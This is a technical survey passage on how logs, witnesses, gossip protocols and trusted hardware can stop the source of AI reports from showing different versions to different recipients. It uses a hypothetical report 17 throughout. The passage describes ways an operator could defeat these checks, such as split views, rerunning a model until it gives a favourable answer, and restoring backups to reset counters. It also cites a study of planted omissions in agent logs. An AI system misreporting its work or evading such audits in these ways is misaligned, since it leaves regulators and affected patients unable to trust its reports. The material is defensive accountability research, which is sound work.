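*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) is an individual's draft for the IETF that covers records such as AI agents' receipts. It requires a log's producer to name the witnesses it relies on, and treats a witness that the producer runs as only a copy of the log.

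Policies can also count organisations instead of machines. The format Valsorda uses can require signatures from several operators while letting each use any of its machines. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and requiring enough regions to meet their own thresholds. Under any of these policies, somebody has to choose the witnesses, because if anyone could join, an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to reach the threshold.

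### From CoSi to the Witness Network

Syta and colleagues called their 2015 system CoSi, and they designed it for thousands of witnesses. A separate signature from each would make every checkpoint large and slow to verify, so CoSi combines them into one. Witness *i* has a secret key *xᵢ* and a public key *Xᵢ* = *G*^(*xᵢ*), where *G* is a fixed element of a group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *Xᵢ* to *xᵢ*. To sign a checkpoint *S*:

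1. Each witness picks a random secret *vᵢ* and sends *Vᵢ* = *G*^(*vᵢ*).
2. The operator multiplies these values to get *V* and computes *c* = *H*(*V* ‖ *S*).
3. Each witness returns *rᵢ* = *vᵢ* − *c*·*xᵢ*, and the operator adds these up to get *r*.

The pair (*c*, *r*) is the joint signature. A recipient multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *X* and checks that

*c* = *H*(*G*^*r* · *X*^*c* ‖ *S*).

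The secret keys cancel out in *G*^*r* · *X*^*c*, which leaves *V*. If some witnesses were offline, the signature lists them and the recipient leaves out their keys. Each witness must prove that it knows its secret key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could construct a public key that made another witness appear to have signed.

In tests of CoSi, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and the signature was less than 100 bytes when nearly all of them took part. Syta and colleagues also added CoSi to the software for a certificate log by changing 315 lines.

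Later systems have far fewer witnesses and list their signatures one after another, which Syta and colleagues considered practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses. Getting many organisations to watch the same logs has been harder. According to transparency.dev, an early network called OmniWitness had trouble distributing new software and updated lists of logs to its members. Witness Network now keeps open lists of logs, and the witnesses that use them add new logs automatically. Valsorda had the new log countersigned by submitting a short entry for the list.

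Sigsum has also moved its log server to the shared witness protocol, and its deployment tools can fetch a central list of logs to witness.

Companies that run certificate logs have begun to offer witnesses too. *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* (Valsorda, July 2025) announced an experimental witness in Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness (one for trials under realistic conditions). The company has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs. These witnesses countersign other people's logs, so running one does not get a company's own certificate logs countersigned.

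Few of these witnesses are ready for serious use. IPng Networks has no launch date for its production witness. Google is still preparing its production witness and warns that it may reset its development witness without notice. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service whose automatic monitoring doesn't alert anyone by phone when the service fails.

### Anchoring checkpoints in a blockchain

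Instead of asking witnesses to countersign each checkpoint, the operator could publish it on a public blockchain, as the Flight Recorder system does. Recipients then rely on the blockchain's rules for keeping its computers in agreement, so they don't have to agree on a list of witnesses or a threshold. An operator would have to defeat those rules to show two histories at the same blockchain address.

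But a blockchain normally stores whatever hash the operator pays to publish, without checking that tree B extends tree A. Mih makes the same distinction for witnesses. A witness that only registers or timestamps a checkpoint shows that the checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not that it continues the earlier log. With a blockchain, recipients or monitors have to request and check the consistency proofs. If the operator publishes both roots at one address, anyone who reads that address can see the conflict. As with the Flight Recorder, recipients must all get the address from the same place.

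Recipients also have to read the blockchain or trust somebody who reads it for them. An auditor could misreport the blockchain's contents to a regulator that has no other source, unless the auditor also supplies a proof that the regulator can check offline. Countersignatures provide such a proof, since the regulator needs only the witnesses' public keys to check them.

Valsorda's witnesses are free, but a blockchain would cost little more for monthly reports. Its main advantage is that nobody has to recruit independent witnesses, which may matter while so few exist. An operator could also use both methods. A split view would then require both corrupt witnesses and a way to keep recipients from seeing the blockchain entry.

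### Who could witness AI reports

Witnesses for report 17 would need to be independent of the source and its relays. Suppose the log has seven witnesses, including the two auditors and the deployer. If all three colluded with the source, the number of corrupt witnesses, *b*, would be 3 and recipients would have to require six countersignatures, so the log would stop whenever two witnesses were offline. If seven unconnected organisations served instead, and at most two were likely to be corrupt, five countersignatures would be enough and the log could keep running with two witnesses offline.

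Recipients could run witnesses too. If the regulator ran one, and the regulator, the hospital and the insurer all required its countersignature, the operator could not show them conflicting trees as long as that witness was honest and kept its records. CoSi lets recipients require a particular witness because its signatures identify which witnesses took part. Requiring the regulator's witness would make the log depend on the regulator's server being online.

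Mih accepts that witnesses cannot show that a log is its producer's only one, so all the recipients would also have to name the same log.

Like the Flight Recorder, witnesses can't detect a report that never reaches the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a similar limit for records of agents' actions. Leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor the independent checkpoints, so everything still verifies. The paper cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

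No group of witnesses seems to exist specifically for AI reports. The closest proposal is Sello, described in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026). In Sello, the online services that an AI agent uses sign encrypted receipts of what they observed and publish them in a log with witnesses. Sello covers agents' actions and relies on existing public logs rather than setting up its own witnesses.

The operator of a log of AI reports could apply to Witness Network today, as Valsorda did for his log. The witnesses would receive only hashes, so the reports could stay confidential. For now, the log would depend largely on testing and staging services. Google runs several of these services and also develops AI models, so reports from Google's own systems would need other witnesses.

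## Recipients comparing what they were shown

Recipients who can't rely on witnesses can look for a split view by comparing the checkpoints they received. Computer scientists call this gossip. Since the operator signs every checkpoint, two recipients who find a conflict already have the evidence for it.

### How two recipients compare checkpoints

Suppose the operator has shown tree A to the regulator and tree B to the hospital.

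1. The regulator and the hospital send each other their latest checkpoints and check the operator's signature on both.
2. If the checkpoints give the same size, they compare the roots. Two different roots for eight entries prove that the operator misbehaved.
3. If the sizes differ, they ask the operator for a consistency proof. If it is valid, there is no conflict.
4. If they get no valid proof, they keep both signed checkpoints and show them to monitors and other recipients.

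Two checkpoints of different sizes are weaker evidence than two of the same size, because an operator that sends no proof might only be offline. A monitor with a copy of the entries can check whether the checkpoints conflict. If the hospital's checkpoint covers nine entries and the regulator's covers eight, the monitor first confirms that its nine entries produce the hospital's root. It then calculates the root of the first eight. If the result differs from the regulator's root, the checkpoints conflict, and anyone with the entries can repeat the calculation.

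A checkpoint covers every report in the log, so the regulator can compare checkpoints with any other user of the log, even one that never received report 17. But an honest log can contain two versions of the report even when the checkpoints match, so without a monitor the regulator and the hospital also have to compare the hashes of their copies. They could compare hashes without a log, but the regulator would have to know who else received the report.

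### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the operator shows tree B to a fraction *q* of a large group of recipients and tree A to the rest. If two recipients meet at random, the chance that they saw different trees is 2*q*(1 − *q*), because either one could be the recipient who saw tree B. After *m* independent comparisons, the chance that at least one pair has found the conflict is

1 − (1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*))^*m*.

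| Share who saw tree B | Chance that one comparison finds the conflict | Chance after 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 2,303 |
| 1% | 2% | 86% | 231 |
| 10% | 18% | Over 99.9% | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 7 |

An operator that deceives only a few recipients is therefore much harder to catch. These are the chances that anyone finds the conflict, though, and a deceived recipient checking its own copy has better odds. If 1% of recipients saw tree B and the hospital is one of them, comparing its copy with one random recipient's exposes the conflict 99% of the time.

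The insurer and the hospital can each compare their checkpoint with the regulator's. These two comparisons cover all three recipients of report 17, so the recipients don't need to rely on chance.

### What makes comparisons fail

The formula assumes that recipients meet at random, but in practice they mostly talk to others in the same country or industry, or to clients of the same auditor. An operator who knows this can show tree A to all of one auditor's clients and tree B to all of another's. Only a comparison between the two groups can then reveal the conflict. If one comparison in 1,000 is between the groups, 100 comparisons have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

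A dishonest recipient can also hide a conflict by claiming to have seen the same tree as everyone else, but it cannot invent one, because that would require a second checkpoint signed by the operator.

Comparisons are also useless if the suspect controls the channel. Suppose the regulator and the hospital exchange checkpoints through the log operator's website. The operator can replace the hospital's checkpoint for tree B with the one for tree A, and the regulator will find the signature valid because the operator signed both. A regulator whose only contact is the first auditor has the same problem if the auditor colludes with the operator. The regulator needs a channel that neither of them controls. For a monthly report, this could be a phone call to the hospital to read out the 64-character root hash.

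### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

Gossip was an early answer to split views in certificate logs. *Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, reviews the main proposals. Laurent Chuat and colleagues published the first one in 2015 and simulated it with recorded internet traffic. With one party in 1,000 taking part, only 11% of users held a checkpoint from the first 24 hours when that period ended. Michael Oxford and colleagues later simulated the same protocol with everyone taking part. After 20 rounds, the latest checkpoint had reached all users, but the chance of detecting a split view was only 40%.

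Linus Nordberg and colleagues wrote an Internet-Draft in which browsers gossip with the websites they visit. If an attacker impersonates a website, the browser keeps what the attacker showed it and sends this to the real site once it connects there. The draft expired without becoming a standard.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) gives practical reasons why gossip between browsers didn't work. Browsers have no standard way to talk to each other, and home routers and firewalls make many users hard to reach. Privacy is also a problem. Checkpoints reveal little about a user, but a browser that asks a log to prove that it contains a certificate reveals to the log which site the user is visiting.

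In 2020 Google proposed an alternative for its Chrome browser, in which users who opt in upload a random selection of the certificates they receive, together with the logs' signed promises to include them. A monitor run by Google then checks whether the logs included them. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker sends *n* false certificates to these users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 false certificates, but only 1% for a single one aimed at one person. Uploading certificates also reveals part of the users' browsing history to Google.

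Most of these obstacles matter less for AI reports. A regulator and a hospital can reach each other, and neither is likely to mind the other knowing it reads the reports. Recipients could also copy Google's arrangement by all sending their reports and receipts to the regulator. The regulator could then compare the copies, but everyone would have to trust it to do so.

### Conflicting checkpoints in real logs

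Brorsson and colleagues argue that better protection is urgent partly because people have detected split views in certificate logs. They cite three incidents in logs run by Izenpe, Venafi and TrustAsia. According to the original reports, operator error caused the first two. The notices about the third contain no indication of an attack.

The Izenpe case came to light in May 2016, when Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, reported that the company signed for two separate logs with one key. He had submitted a certificate to the test log and received a promise to include it, which browsers would accept as coming from the production log. More than 24 hours later, the certificate was still missing from the production log. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor, confirmed the problem the same day and called on Chrome to stop trusting the production log. He argued that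 checkpoints would be worthless as evidence if operators could excuse a conflict by saying that one checkpoint came from a different log. Izenpe admitted that using the same key was a mistake and shut down the test log. Chrome dropped the production log anyway, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, gave the shared key as the cause of the two conflicting views.

The second incident was a failed recovery. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017), posted in February 2017, shows two checkpoints from Venafi's certificate log. Certificate logs call these signed tree heads, or STHs. One covered 90,161 entries and the other 90,167, and the log could not produce a valid consistency proof between them. According to Venafi's incident report, an Amazon outage had stopped the log's backups while the log kept growing. Amazon's software then shut down the server automatically, and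 the log restarted from an old backup. It signed a checkpoint for a history that conflicted with the one it had already published. The wrong checkpoint was online for about two minutes and reached nine monitors.

Ben Laurie, one of the designers of certificate logs, argued against removing Venafi's log if the company could show that the log now contained every certificate from the wrong version, because it would then have met the intent of the system. Ayer replied that an operator cannot take back a signed checkpoint, so every monitor that saw it would keep raising the alarm unless somebody built a system for cancelling checkpoints. Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would drop the log, a change that affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

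The cause of the third incident is less clear. In November 2020, *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported two inconsistent checkpoints from one of TrustAsia's logs, covering 228,935 and 455,962 entries. Two weeks later, *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021* (O'Brien, 2020) announced that Chrome would retire that log and a second one with the same problem. Both logs were new, and Chrome did not yet rely on them. The announcement leaves the explanation to TrustAsia's own investigation.

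An attack on TrustAsia is unlikely, judging by the causes of other log failures. Ayer counts 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. Four involved conflicting checkpoints. Only one of the 23 had a security compromise as its root cause, probably the one he lists as the compromise of a private key. That description fits a DigiCert log that attackers broke into in May 2020 through flaws in its management software, possibly stealing its signing key. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour.

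Someone who finds two conflicting checkpoints for a log of AI reports should therefore consider a bad backup or a configuration mistake before assuming fraud. But the incidents are weak evidence of how common deliberate split views are. Venafi's mistake was easy to find because the log showed both versions to the same monitors, so Ayer could compare the new entries with those he had saved earlier, whereas an attacker would try to show the second version only to the victim.

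### What recipients have to share to find the culprit

A conflict between checkpoints does not always show who caused it. Treitz examines this problem with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks or proves that it contains none. In the model, certificate issuers, logs and monitors can all be dishonest. A method for assigning blame passes only if it identifies everyone responsible for a false certificate and no one else.

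Treitz models one form of gossip, in which a browser sends its checkpoint directly to a monitor. The results below assume that the monitor is honest but the logs may not be.

| What the browser sends to the monitor | Can the monitor identify a dishonest log? | Can it identify a dishonest issuer? | Equivalent for report 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | The hospital keeps its copy to itself |
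| A checkpoint (gossip) | Yes | No | The hospital sends its checkpoint |
| The certificate and the logs' promises (Google's method) | Yes | Yes | The hospital sends its report and receipt |

Gossip does not identify the issuer because a checkpoint contains only a hash of the entries. Suppose a log gives a browser a tree that contains a certificate and gives the monitor a tree without it. The monitor detects that the trees conflict and correctly attributes the conflict to the log. But it never receives the certificate, so it cannot determine whether the issuer did anything wrong. The log could also cause a false alarm by hiding a properly issued certificate.

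Similarly, with report 17, if the hospital sends the regulator only its checkpoint, the regulator can prove that the log's operator showed two histories. The trees might differ in an unrelated entry, so the regulator needs the hospital's signed copy to prove that the source signed two reports.

In Treitz's model, a website's owner also tells the monitor which certificates are genuine. The regulator has no such source for report 17, so two conflicting signed texts would prove equivocation without showing which text is true.

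A dishonest monitor can defeat all of these methods by ignoring the evidence it receives. Treitz therefore tests an addition to Google's method in which the monitor gives the browser a signed receipt. If a false certificate later turns up, the receipt helps prove that the monitor failed to act. In the model, the receipt makes it possible to hold issuers, logs and monitors responsible even if all three can be dishonest. Treitz presents the addition as a demonstration rather than a fully worked-out proposal. For report 17, the hospital could likewise ask the regulator to sign for the copy it received.

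### Letting random users vouch for the log

Finding an independent channel is harder when millions of people communicate only through the company they want to check. Messaging services have this problem with key transparency, which uses a log to show which encryption key belongs to which user. Brorsson and colleagues criticise Apple's iMessage for sending gossip inside encrypted messages that pass through Apple. They argue that Apple could give a victim false keys, read the messages and alter the gossip.

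Their own protocol replaces pairwise comparisons with a lottery. Time runs in fixed periods called epochs, and in each one:

1. The operator collects new data and sends every user a signed copy of the current view.
2. Each user runs a lottery with a secret key and a random number that everyone shares. Nobody else can predict the result, but winners can prove that they won.
3. The winners sign the view they received and send their endorsements to the operator.
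4. Every user downloads the endorsements and accepts the view only if at least *k* winners endorsed it and none endorsed a different one. Otherwise the user stops using the system for good, hence the name *Consistency-or-Die*.

The operator has to send out its views before it knows who the winners are, so it cannot choose which of them to corrupt. Its best attack is to show one view to half the honest users and another view to the other half, while corrupt winners endorse both. If *H* honest and *M* malicious users are active and each wins with probability *p*, the threshold must satisfy

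(*M* + *H*/2)*p* < *k* < *Hp*,

with enough room on both sides to allow for luck in the lottery. The lower limit stops two conflicting views from both getting enough endorsements. It is the same rule as 2*k* > *w* + *b* for witnesses, applied to the expected number of winners. The upper limit ensures that an honest operator can collect enough endorsements. Both can hold only if *M* is less than half of *H*.

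Brorsson and colleagues calculate how many endorsements each view needs to keep the chance of failure at about 2⁻⁸⁰ for a billion users, 20% of them inactive. The threshold is 944 if 1% of all users are malicious and 12,584 if 20% are. An iPhone 12 takes about two seconds to check 1,000 endorsements, so checking 12,584 would take about 25 seconds.

The users need no outside channel and no fixed list of witnesses, but the limit on malicious users is a strong assumption. Fake accounts count toward that limit, and a company that runs its own user directory could create many. A user who refuses to continue also doesn't learn who is at fault. Endorsements may be missing because the operator showed a split view or because somebody blocked the messages.

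Three recipients are far too few for such a lottery. The protocol would suit reports that an AI company publishes to all its users, who could check that everyone received the same text. A hospital could hardly stop using a prescription system permanently because of one network failure, so it would need a less drastic response than the protocol requires.

### Comparing through the suspect's own server

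*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) also assumes that users communicate through the company they want to check. Its protocol relies on people who already know each other, such as contacts in a messaging app, and is meant to give them evidence they can publish. The users only have to agree on a piece of data that the server sends out each epoch, and that data could in principle be a checkpoint or a report.

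Users can sign what they received and send it to each other through the server, but this works only if the regulator has the hospital's real public key. If the regulator gets the key from the server, the server can supply a false one and sign a false checkpoint to match. A key log would normally expose the false key, but only if everyone sees the same log, which is what the users are trying to establish.

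Users could exchange keys in person once, at the start, but that works only until someone loses a phone and has to create a new key. The server can then give everyone else a false key for that person, and give that person false keys for everyone else. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that no protocol can prevent this if people who reset their keys communicate only through the server.

If one trusted contact were enough to vouch for a new key, a single compromised contact could vouch for a false one. The server could then use that key to vouch for more false keys throughout the network. Fortress therefore requires a majority. If Bob resets his key, Alice accepts the new one only after most of Bob's other contacts have confirmed it. She counts only people whose keys she has already accepted. The confirmations can travel through the server because it cannot forge the signatures of honest contacts.

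Alice may not know any of Bob's other contacts, so Fortress also gives users the names and keys of their contacts' contacts. To avoid a separate signature for every key, the server publishes one hash-like digest of the whole key directory each epoch. Each user checks that the digest matches the keys of the people they know, then signs it. If the signed digest is the same one Alice received, the signature confirms all the keys the signer checked.

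Users still have to communicate outside the server. After resetting a key, a user has to meet or call one direct contact who has not reset theirs in the last five epochs, for example to scan a code from that person's phone. The user may have to make more calls if other contacts have also reset recently. Users also call each other if a signature fails, an expected message doesn't arrive or too many of their contacts have unconfirmed keys. None of these three problems should occur if the server is honest. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that any such protocol needs at least one exchange outside the server per reset.

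In return, Fortress guarantees that in every epoch either all users accept the same data or at least one honest user obtains proof of misbehaviour that anyone can check. This holds even if the server behaves arbitrarily and compromises some users, as long as the compromised users are not too close together in the network of contacts. With *Consistency-or-Die*, a user who detects a problem may have no proof to show anyone else.

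The proof assumes that all users are online in every epoch and that the epochs are synchronized. In practice, users switch off their phones, and a hospital's server may be down for maintenance. Kucherenko and colleagues say that the protocol is not ready for deployment and present it as a first proof that the goal is achievable.

The regulator, the insurer and the hospital hardly need Fortress, because they rarely change keys and can confirm a new one by phone. Fortress is more relevant to individual users who receive an AI company's reports through its app, if the app also lets them contact people they know. Many AI products have no contact list, so their makers would have to add one first.

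### Comparing records of AI conversations

Of these methods, only *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) was designed for the output of language models. It is meant to let users prove what a chatbot told them. Courts already use such conversations as evidence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, the plaintiffs submitted complete chat records. But screenshots are easy to fake, and the company that runs the chatbot can change the records on its servers.

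An ordinary log is a poor fit for conversations, because users edit earlier questions, ask for new answers and delete chats. An edited question creates a second branch of the conversation, which resembles a split view but is legitimate. VCT handles this with three layers:

1. Each question and its answer form one record, and the records in each branch of a conversation form a hash chain.
2. The final hashes of all the branches form a Merkle tree, whose root stands for the whole conversation.
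3. The roots of all the conversations form another Merkle tree, whose root stands for the user's account.

The user and the server both sign the account root. If the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a marker that preserves cryptographic evidence of the earlier state.

A dishonest server could still show one history on the user's phone and another on the user's laptop. To detect this, the devices exchange signed account roots over encrypted channels. The roots may also differ when the server is honest, for instance because the user wrote on both devices before they had synchronised. VCT has fixed rules for merging such changes, so an honest delay should not look like a fork. If two roots still conflict, their signatures are evidence against the server.

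The devices derive the user's signing key themselves instead of getting it from the server, so they avoid the circular problem that Fortress has to solve. A server that carries their messages could still block them.

VCT also lets users share part of a conversation. The system copies the chosen records into a separate hash chain, and the user and the server both sign its final hash. A recipient can then check that nobody has altered the excerpt, even if the user later changes or deletes the original conversation.

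The overhead is small. In a prototype, the cryptographic work for the main operations took from less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 KB of text, the hashes, signatures and other security data added about 190 bytes of storage, or 0.9%.

VCT compares only one user's devices, so it would not detect the conflict over report 17. If the first auditor and the deployer each asked the AI system for the report in their own accounts, one could receive "no failures" and the other "three failures". Each account would be consistent across its owner's devices, and the two account roots would differ even if the reports matched, because they cover different conversations. The auditor and the deployer could share their excerpts with the regulator and the hospital, and both excerpts would pass every check.

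The joint signature also protects recipients less than it protects the user. It stops either side from changing the record alone, but an auditor who colludes with the AI company can get any text signed by both. The regulator and the hospital could compare their excerpts, but differences would prove equivocation only if both excerpts carried the same report number and version.

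## Trusted hardware that stops a source from issuing two versions

Comparing copies exposes a source only after it has signed two versions of a report. A tamper-resistant device can prevent the second signature. The device holds a signing key that the source cannot read, and it signs at most one text for each report number. If the regulator and the hospital each hold a report 17 signed by the same device, they know without contacting each other that their copies match.

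### A log inside the device

Chun and colleagues described such a device in 2007 and called it attested append-only memory, or A2M. It stores logs made up of numbered slots and offers three main operations:

- **Append** puts a value in the next free slot.
- **Lookup** returns a signed statement of what a given slot contains.
- **End** returns a signed statement of the last slot in use.

No operation replaces a stored value, so once the source has put the hash of "no failures" in slot 17, every lookup of that slot returns the same hash. The source sends the signed statement with the report, and each recipient checks that the slot number is 17 and that the hash matches its copy of the report.

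The end operation can also reveal a correction that a relay has held back. The regulator sends the source a random number, and the device includes it in its signed reply, so nobody can answer with an old statement. If the source has put a correction in slot 18, the reply shows that slot 18 is in use. The first auditor could block the exchange, but it could not fake a reply showing slot 17 as the last one in use.

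The device has limited memory, so the source may delete the oldest entries or skip slots. Looking up a deleted entry or skipped slot returns "forgotten" or "skipped", never a different value.

Chun and colleagues list five ways to build A2M, including a separate service run by a trusted provider, isolated software on the same machine, and dedicated hardware. All five withstand outsiders who break into the machine's main software, but only the separate service and the hardware withstand a malicious operator. For AI reports, the operator is part of the source, so the other three offer little protection. The version Chun and colleagues tested was software.

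### A counter that only goes up

Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that the log itself can stay in ordinary storage. Their device needs little more than a key and a counter that never goes down. Suppose the counter stands at 16 and the source wants to issue report 17:

1. The source gives the device the new counter value, 17, and the hash of the report.
2. The device checks that 17 is not lower than the current value.
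3. It signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains its own identity, the counter's identity, the old value (16), the new value (17) and the hash.
4. It sets the counter to 17 and returns the attestation.

If the source then submits the hash of "three failures" with the value 17, the device signs that too, but both the old and the new value in the attestation are 17. Recipients must therefore check that the old value is lower than the new one, because software that checked only the new value would accept both texts. An attestation with two equal values shows only the counter's current value. It does the same job as A2M's end operation if the source submits the regulator's random number instead of a hash.

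An attestation that raises the counter from *c* to *c′* uses up every value above *c*, up to and including *c′*. No two attestations use up the same value. If a message counts as valid for a number only when its attestation raised the counter to that number, then each number has at most one valid message. The device then meets the condition that Clement and colleagues set for ruling out equivocation.

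Levin and colleagues identify four ways this could fail. The design rules out two of them, a counter going down and two counters on one device sharing an identity. Levin and colleagues assume that no one can break the cryptography, and users have to trust the manufacturer not to give two devices the same identity.

They also argue that a simpler device would not work, because attesting *n* messages requires at least log₂ *n* bits of memory. With less, the device has fewer than *n* possible states, so it must be in the same state before two different messages. It would then have no record of the first message when it signed the second.

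#### Linking the counter to the report number

The device receives only a hash of the report, so it cannot check the report number in the text. The source could attest "no failures" with counter value 17 and "three failures" with counter value 18, but label both texts as report 17. Recipients therefore need a rule that a report's number must equal its counter value.

Levin and colleagues illustrate the danger with BitTorrent, where users trade pieces of a file. Suppose a user, Mallory, has to attest to the list of pieces she holds, with the length of the list as the counter value. She receives piece *a* and attests to a list containing only *a*. After receiving *b* and *c*, she attests to a two-piece list of *b* and *c*, which hides *a*. She has used each counter value only once, but her two lists conflict. Levin and colleagues prevent this by including the latest piece received in each attestation.

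Corrections complicate the rule for reports, because version 2 of report 17 needs its own counter value. A TrInc device can create many counters, which it numbers in order without ever reusing a number. The source could therefore reserve counter 17 for report 17 and use that counter's values as version numbers. The regulator could then check whether a correction exists by asking for the current value of counter 17.

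### Why recipients also need signatures they can pass on

TrInc devices can sign with a key that several devices share, which is faster than using a private key. But only someone with one of those devices can check the attestation, so a court or an insurer without one would have to trust someone else's check. Clement and colleagues show that this difference affects how many faulty parties a group can tolerate.

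Their Claim 3.1 is that reliable broadcast still needs *n* > 3*f* if nobody can equivocate but recipients cannot prove to others who sent a message. Messages may again take arbitrarily long to arrive. The proof uses four runs, shown here with a source, an auditor and a regulator, one of whom may be faulty.

| Run | The source issues | Faulty party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "No failures" | The regulator, which crashes at the start | The auditor accepts "no failures" by time *t* |
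| 2 | "No failures" | The source, which crashes after time *t*; its messages never reach the regulator | The auditor has accepted "no failures", so the regulator must eventually accept it too, having heard only from the auditor |
| 3 | "No failures" | Nobody, but the source's messages to the regulator are slow | The regulator sees the same as in run 2 and accepts "no failures" |
| 4 | "Three failures" | The auditor, which sends the regulator the same messages as in run 3 | The regulator accepts "no failures", and the source accepts "three failures" |

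In run 4, the auditor lies without equivocating, because it only sends messages it would have sent in run 3. For larger groups, three sets of *f* parties take the three roles. Signatures that anyone can check would stop this lie, because the auditor would need the source's signature on "no failures". But signatures alone are not enough either, as Claim 3.2 showed.

With both properties, 2*f* + 1 parties are enough to reach agreement. Clement and colleagues prove this by converting any protocol that tolerates *f* crashes into one that tolerates *f* Byzantine parties, with the same number of parties and messages. Each message carries a counter value and the sender's full history of signed messages. The receiver replays that history to check that it leads to the message, then checks every message in the history the same way. The counter stops the sender from showing different histories to different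 receivers. A faulty party can then do little more than follow the protocol or stop sending messages.

If each of the seven parties to report 17 had a device and could exchange messages with all the others, they could then tolerate three faulty parties instead of two. Clement and colleagues concede that replaying almost the entire system is impractical. Replaying also requires that the same inputs always lead to the same messages, so a language model that words report 17 differently on each run would fail the check unless the history also recorded its random choices.

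Using fewer parties also removes the guaranteed honest overlap that the broadcast protocols relied on. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* that with 2*f* + 1 parties, two groups of *f* + 1 may share only a faulty party. Protocols need extra steps to make up for this, and in earlier designs the number of messages typically grew at least as fast as *n*².

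*RECIPE* (Giantsidi, Giortamis et al., 2025) avoids the replay by running the whole protocol inside trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that protect their code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. A machine gets the keys only after proving that it runs the approved code, and each message carries a sequence number. The other machines can then trust it to follow the protocol, so nobody has to check its history.

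Giantsidi and colleagues converted four existing protocols for crash faults and checked the security of the general design with Tamarin. The converted protocols handled up to 24 times as many operations per second as PBFT, an established protocol for 3*f* + 1 machines, and up to 5.9 times as many as Damysus, a newer protocol. Part of the gain comes from faster networking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trusted hardware. Monthly reports don't need this speed, but the results show that a system with 2*f* + 1 machines is achievable in practice.

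#### Messages that do not arrive

Trusted counters cannot make a relay deliver a report. Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, compare them with hardware that gives all parties a shared memory, where each party can read every area but write only in its own. Suppose the regulator and the hospital each write the report they received in their own area and then read the other's. Whoever writes second will find the other's entry, so at least one of them learns what the other received. With counters or trusted logs, slow messages can keep both from hearing from each other in time. Ben-David and Nayak prove this for groups in which more than one party may be faulty.

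They also note that 2*f* + 1 parties are enough only for a weak form of agreement. Suppose several auditors start with their own findings and must settle on one that an honest auditor made. Without a known limit on delays, agreement of this kind requires *n* > 3*f*, even with trusted hardware.

### Binding a report to a model and a run

A counter fixes which text is report 17 but gives no information about where the text came from. The grant-evaluation design that Bicakci published in April 2026 covers the origin. A language model scores each application inside a trusted execution environment, which produces evidence in these steps:

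1. When the environment starts, the processor computes a combined hash of the software, the model's weights, the scoring rules and the prompt template. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer has certified, together with a time and a random number from whoever wants to check it.
3. The model evaluates the application.
4. The environment signs a record of the evaluation with a key that it created for this session. The record contains hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output. It also contains the measurement, the output itself and a time from an outside timestamping service.

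An appeals board can then verify that the approved model and rules produced the scores and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. It checks the measurement against a published list of approved versions and the first hash against the application on file.

For report 17, the month's prescription records would take the place of the application. The regulator could verify that a particular model and prompt had turned those records into "no failures". It would still need another way to check that the records were complete, because the operator could remove the three failures before running the model. Bicakci also stresses that a faulty model can produce a perfectly attested evaluation. Bicakci gives no performance measurements for the design and recommends testing the overhead where an agency plans to use it.

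### How an operator can still get two attested reports

Bicakci's record contains no counter, and the design does not limit the number of runs. An operator could process the same prescription records twice, get "no failures" once and "three failures" once, and send a different result to each auditor. Both results would pass every check. If the operator logged the records of both runs, a monitor could find them, but only if it treated a second evaluation of the same prescription records as a violation.

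A counter that rises when the source releases a report would prevent a second release, but the operator could still choose which run to release. If a model writes "no failures" on 10% of runs, an operator who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting that answer at least once. The environment could instead raise the counter before each run and include the new value in the record. Recipients of run 22 would then know that 21 earlier runs existed and could ask for them. This arrangement combines TrInc with Bicakci's design, and neither paper tests it. The operator could also change the records slightly between runs instead of relying on random variation, so recipients should check that all runs used the same input.

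A large AI service runs on many machines, and each could have its own counter. One device could attest "no failures" as report 17 while another attests "three failures" as report 17, without either breaking its rules. Chun and colleagues therefore treat the device's key and the log's identifier as part of the machine's identity, which everyone must know in advance. For AI reports, a contract could name one device that numbers all reports, however many machines run the model. If that device is replaced, all recipients have to learn of the replacement and the last number the old device used. Otherwise the source could keep using the old device for some of them.

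A trusted execution environment may keep its saved data on the operator's disk. Encryption stops the operator from reading or changing the data, but the operator could restore a backup from before report 17. The counter would return to 16, and the environment would attest a second report 17. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a counter in permanent memory that the operator cannot reset.

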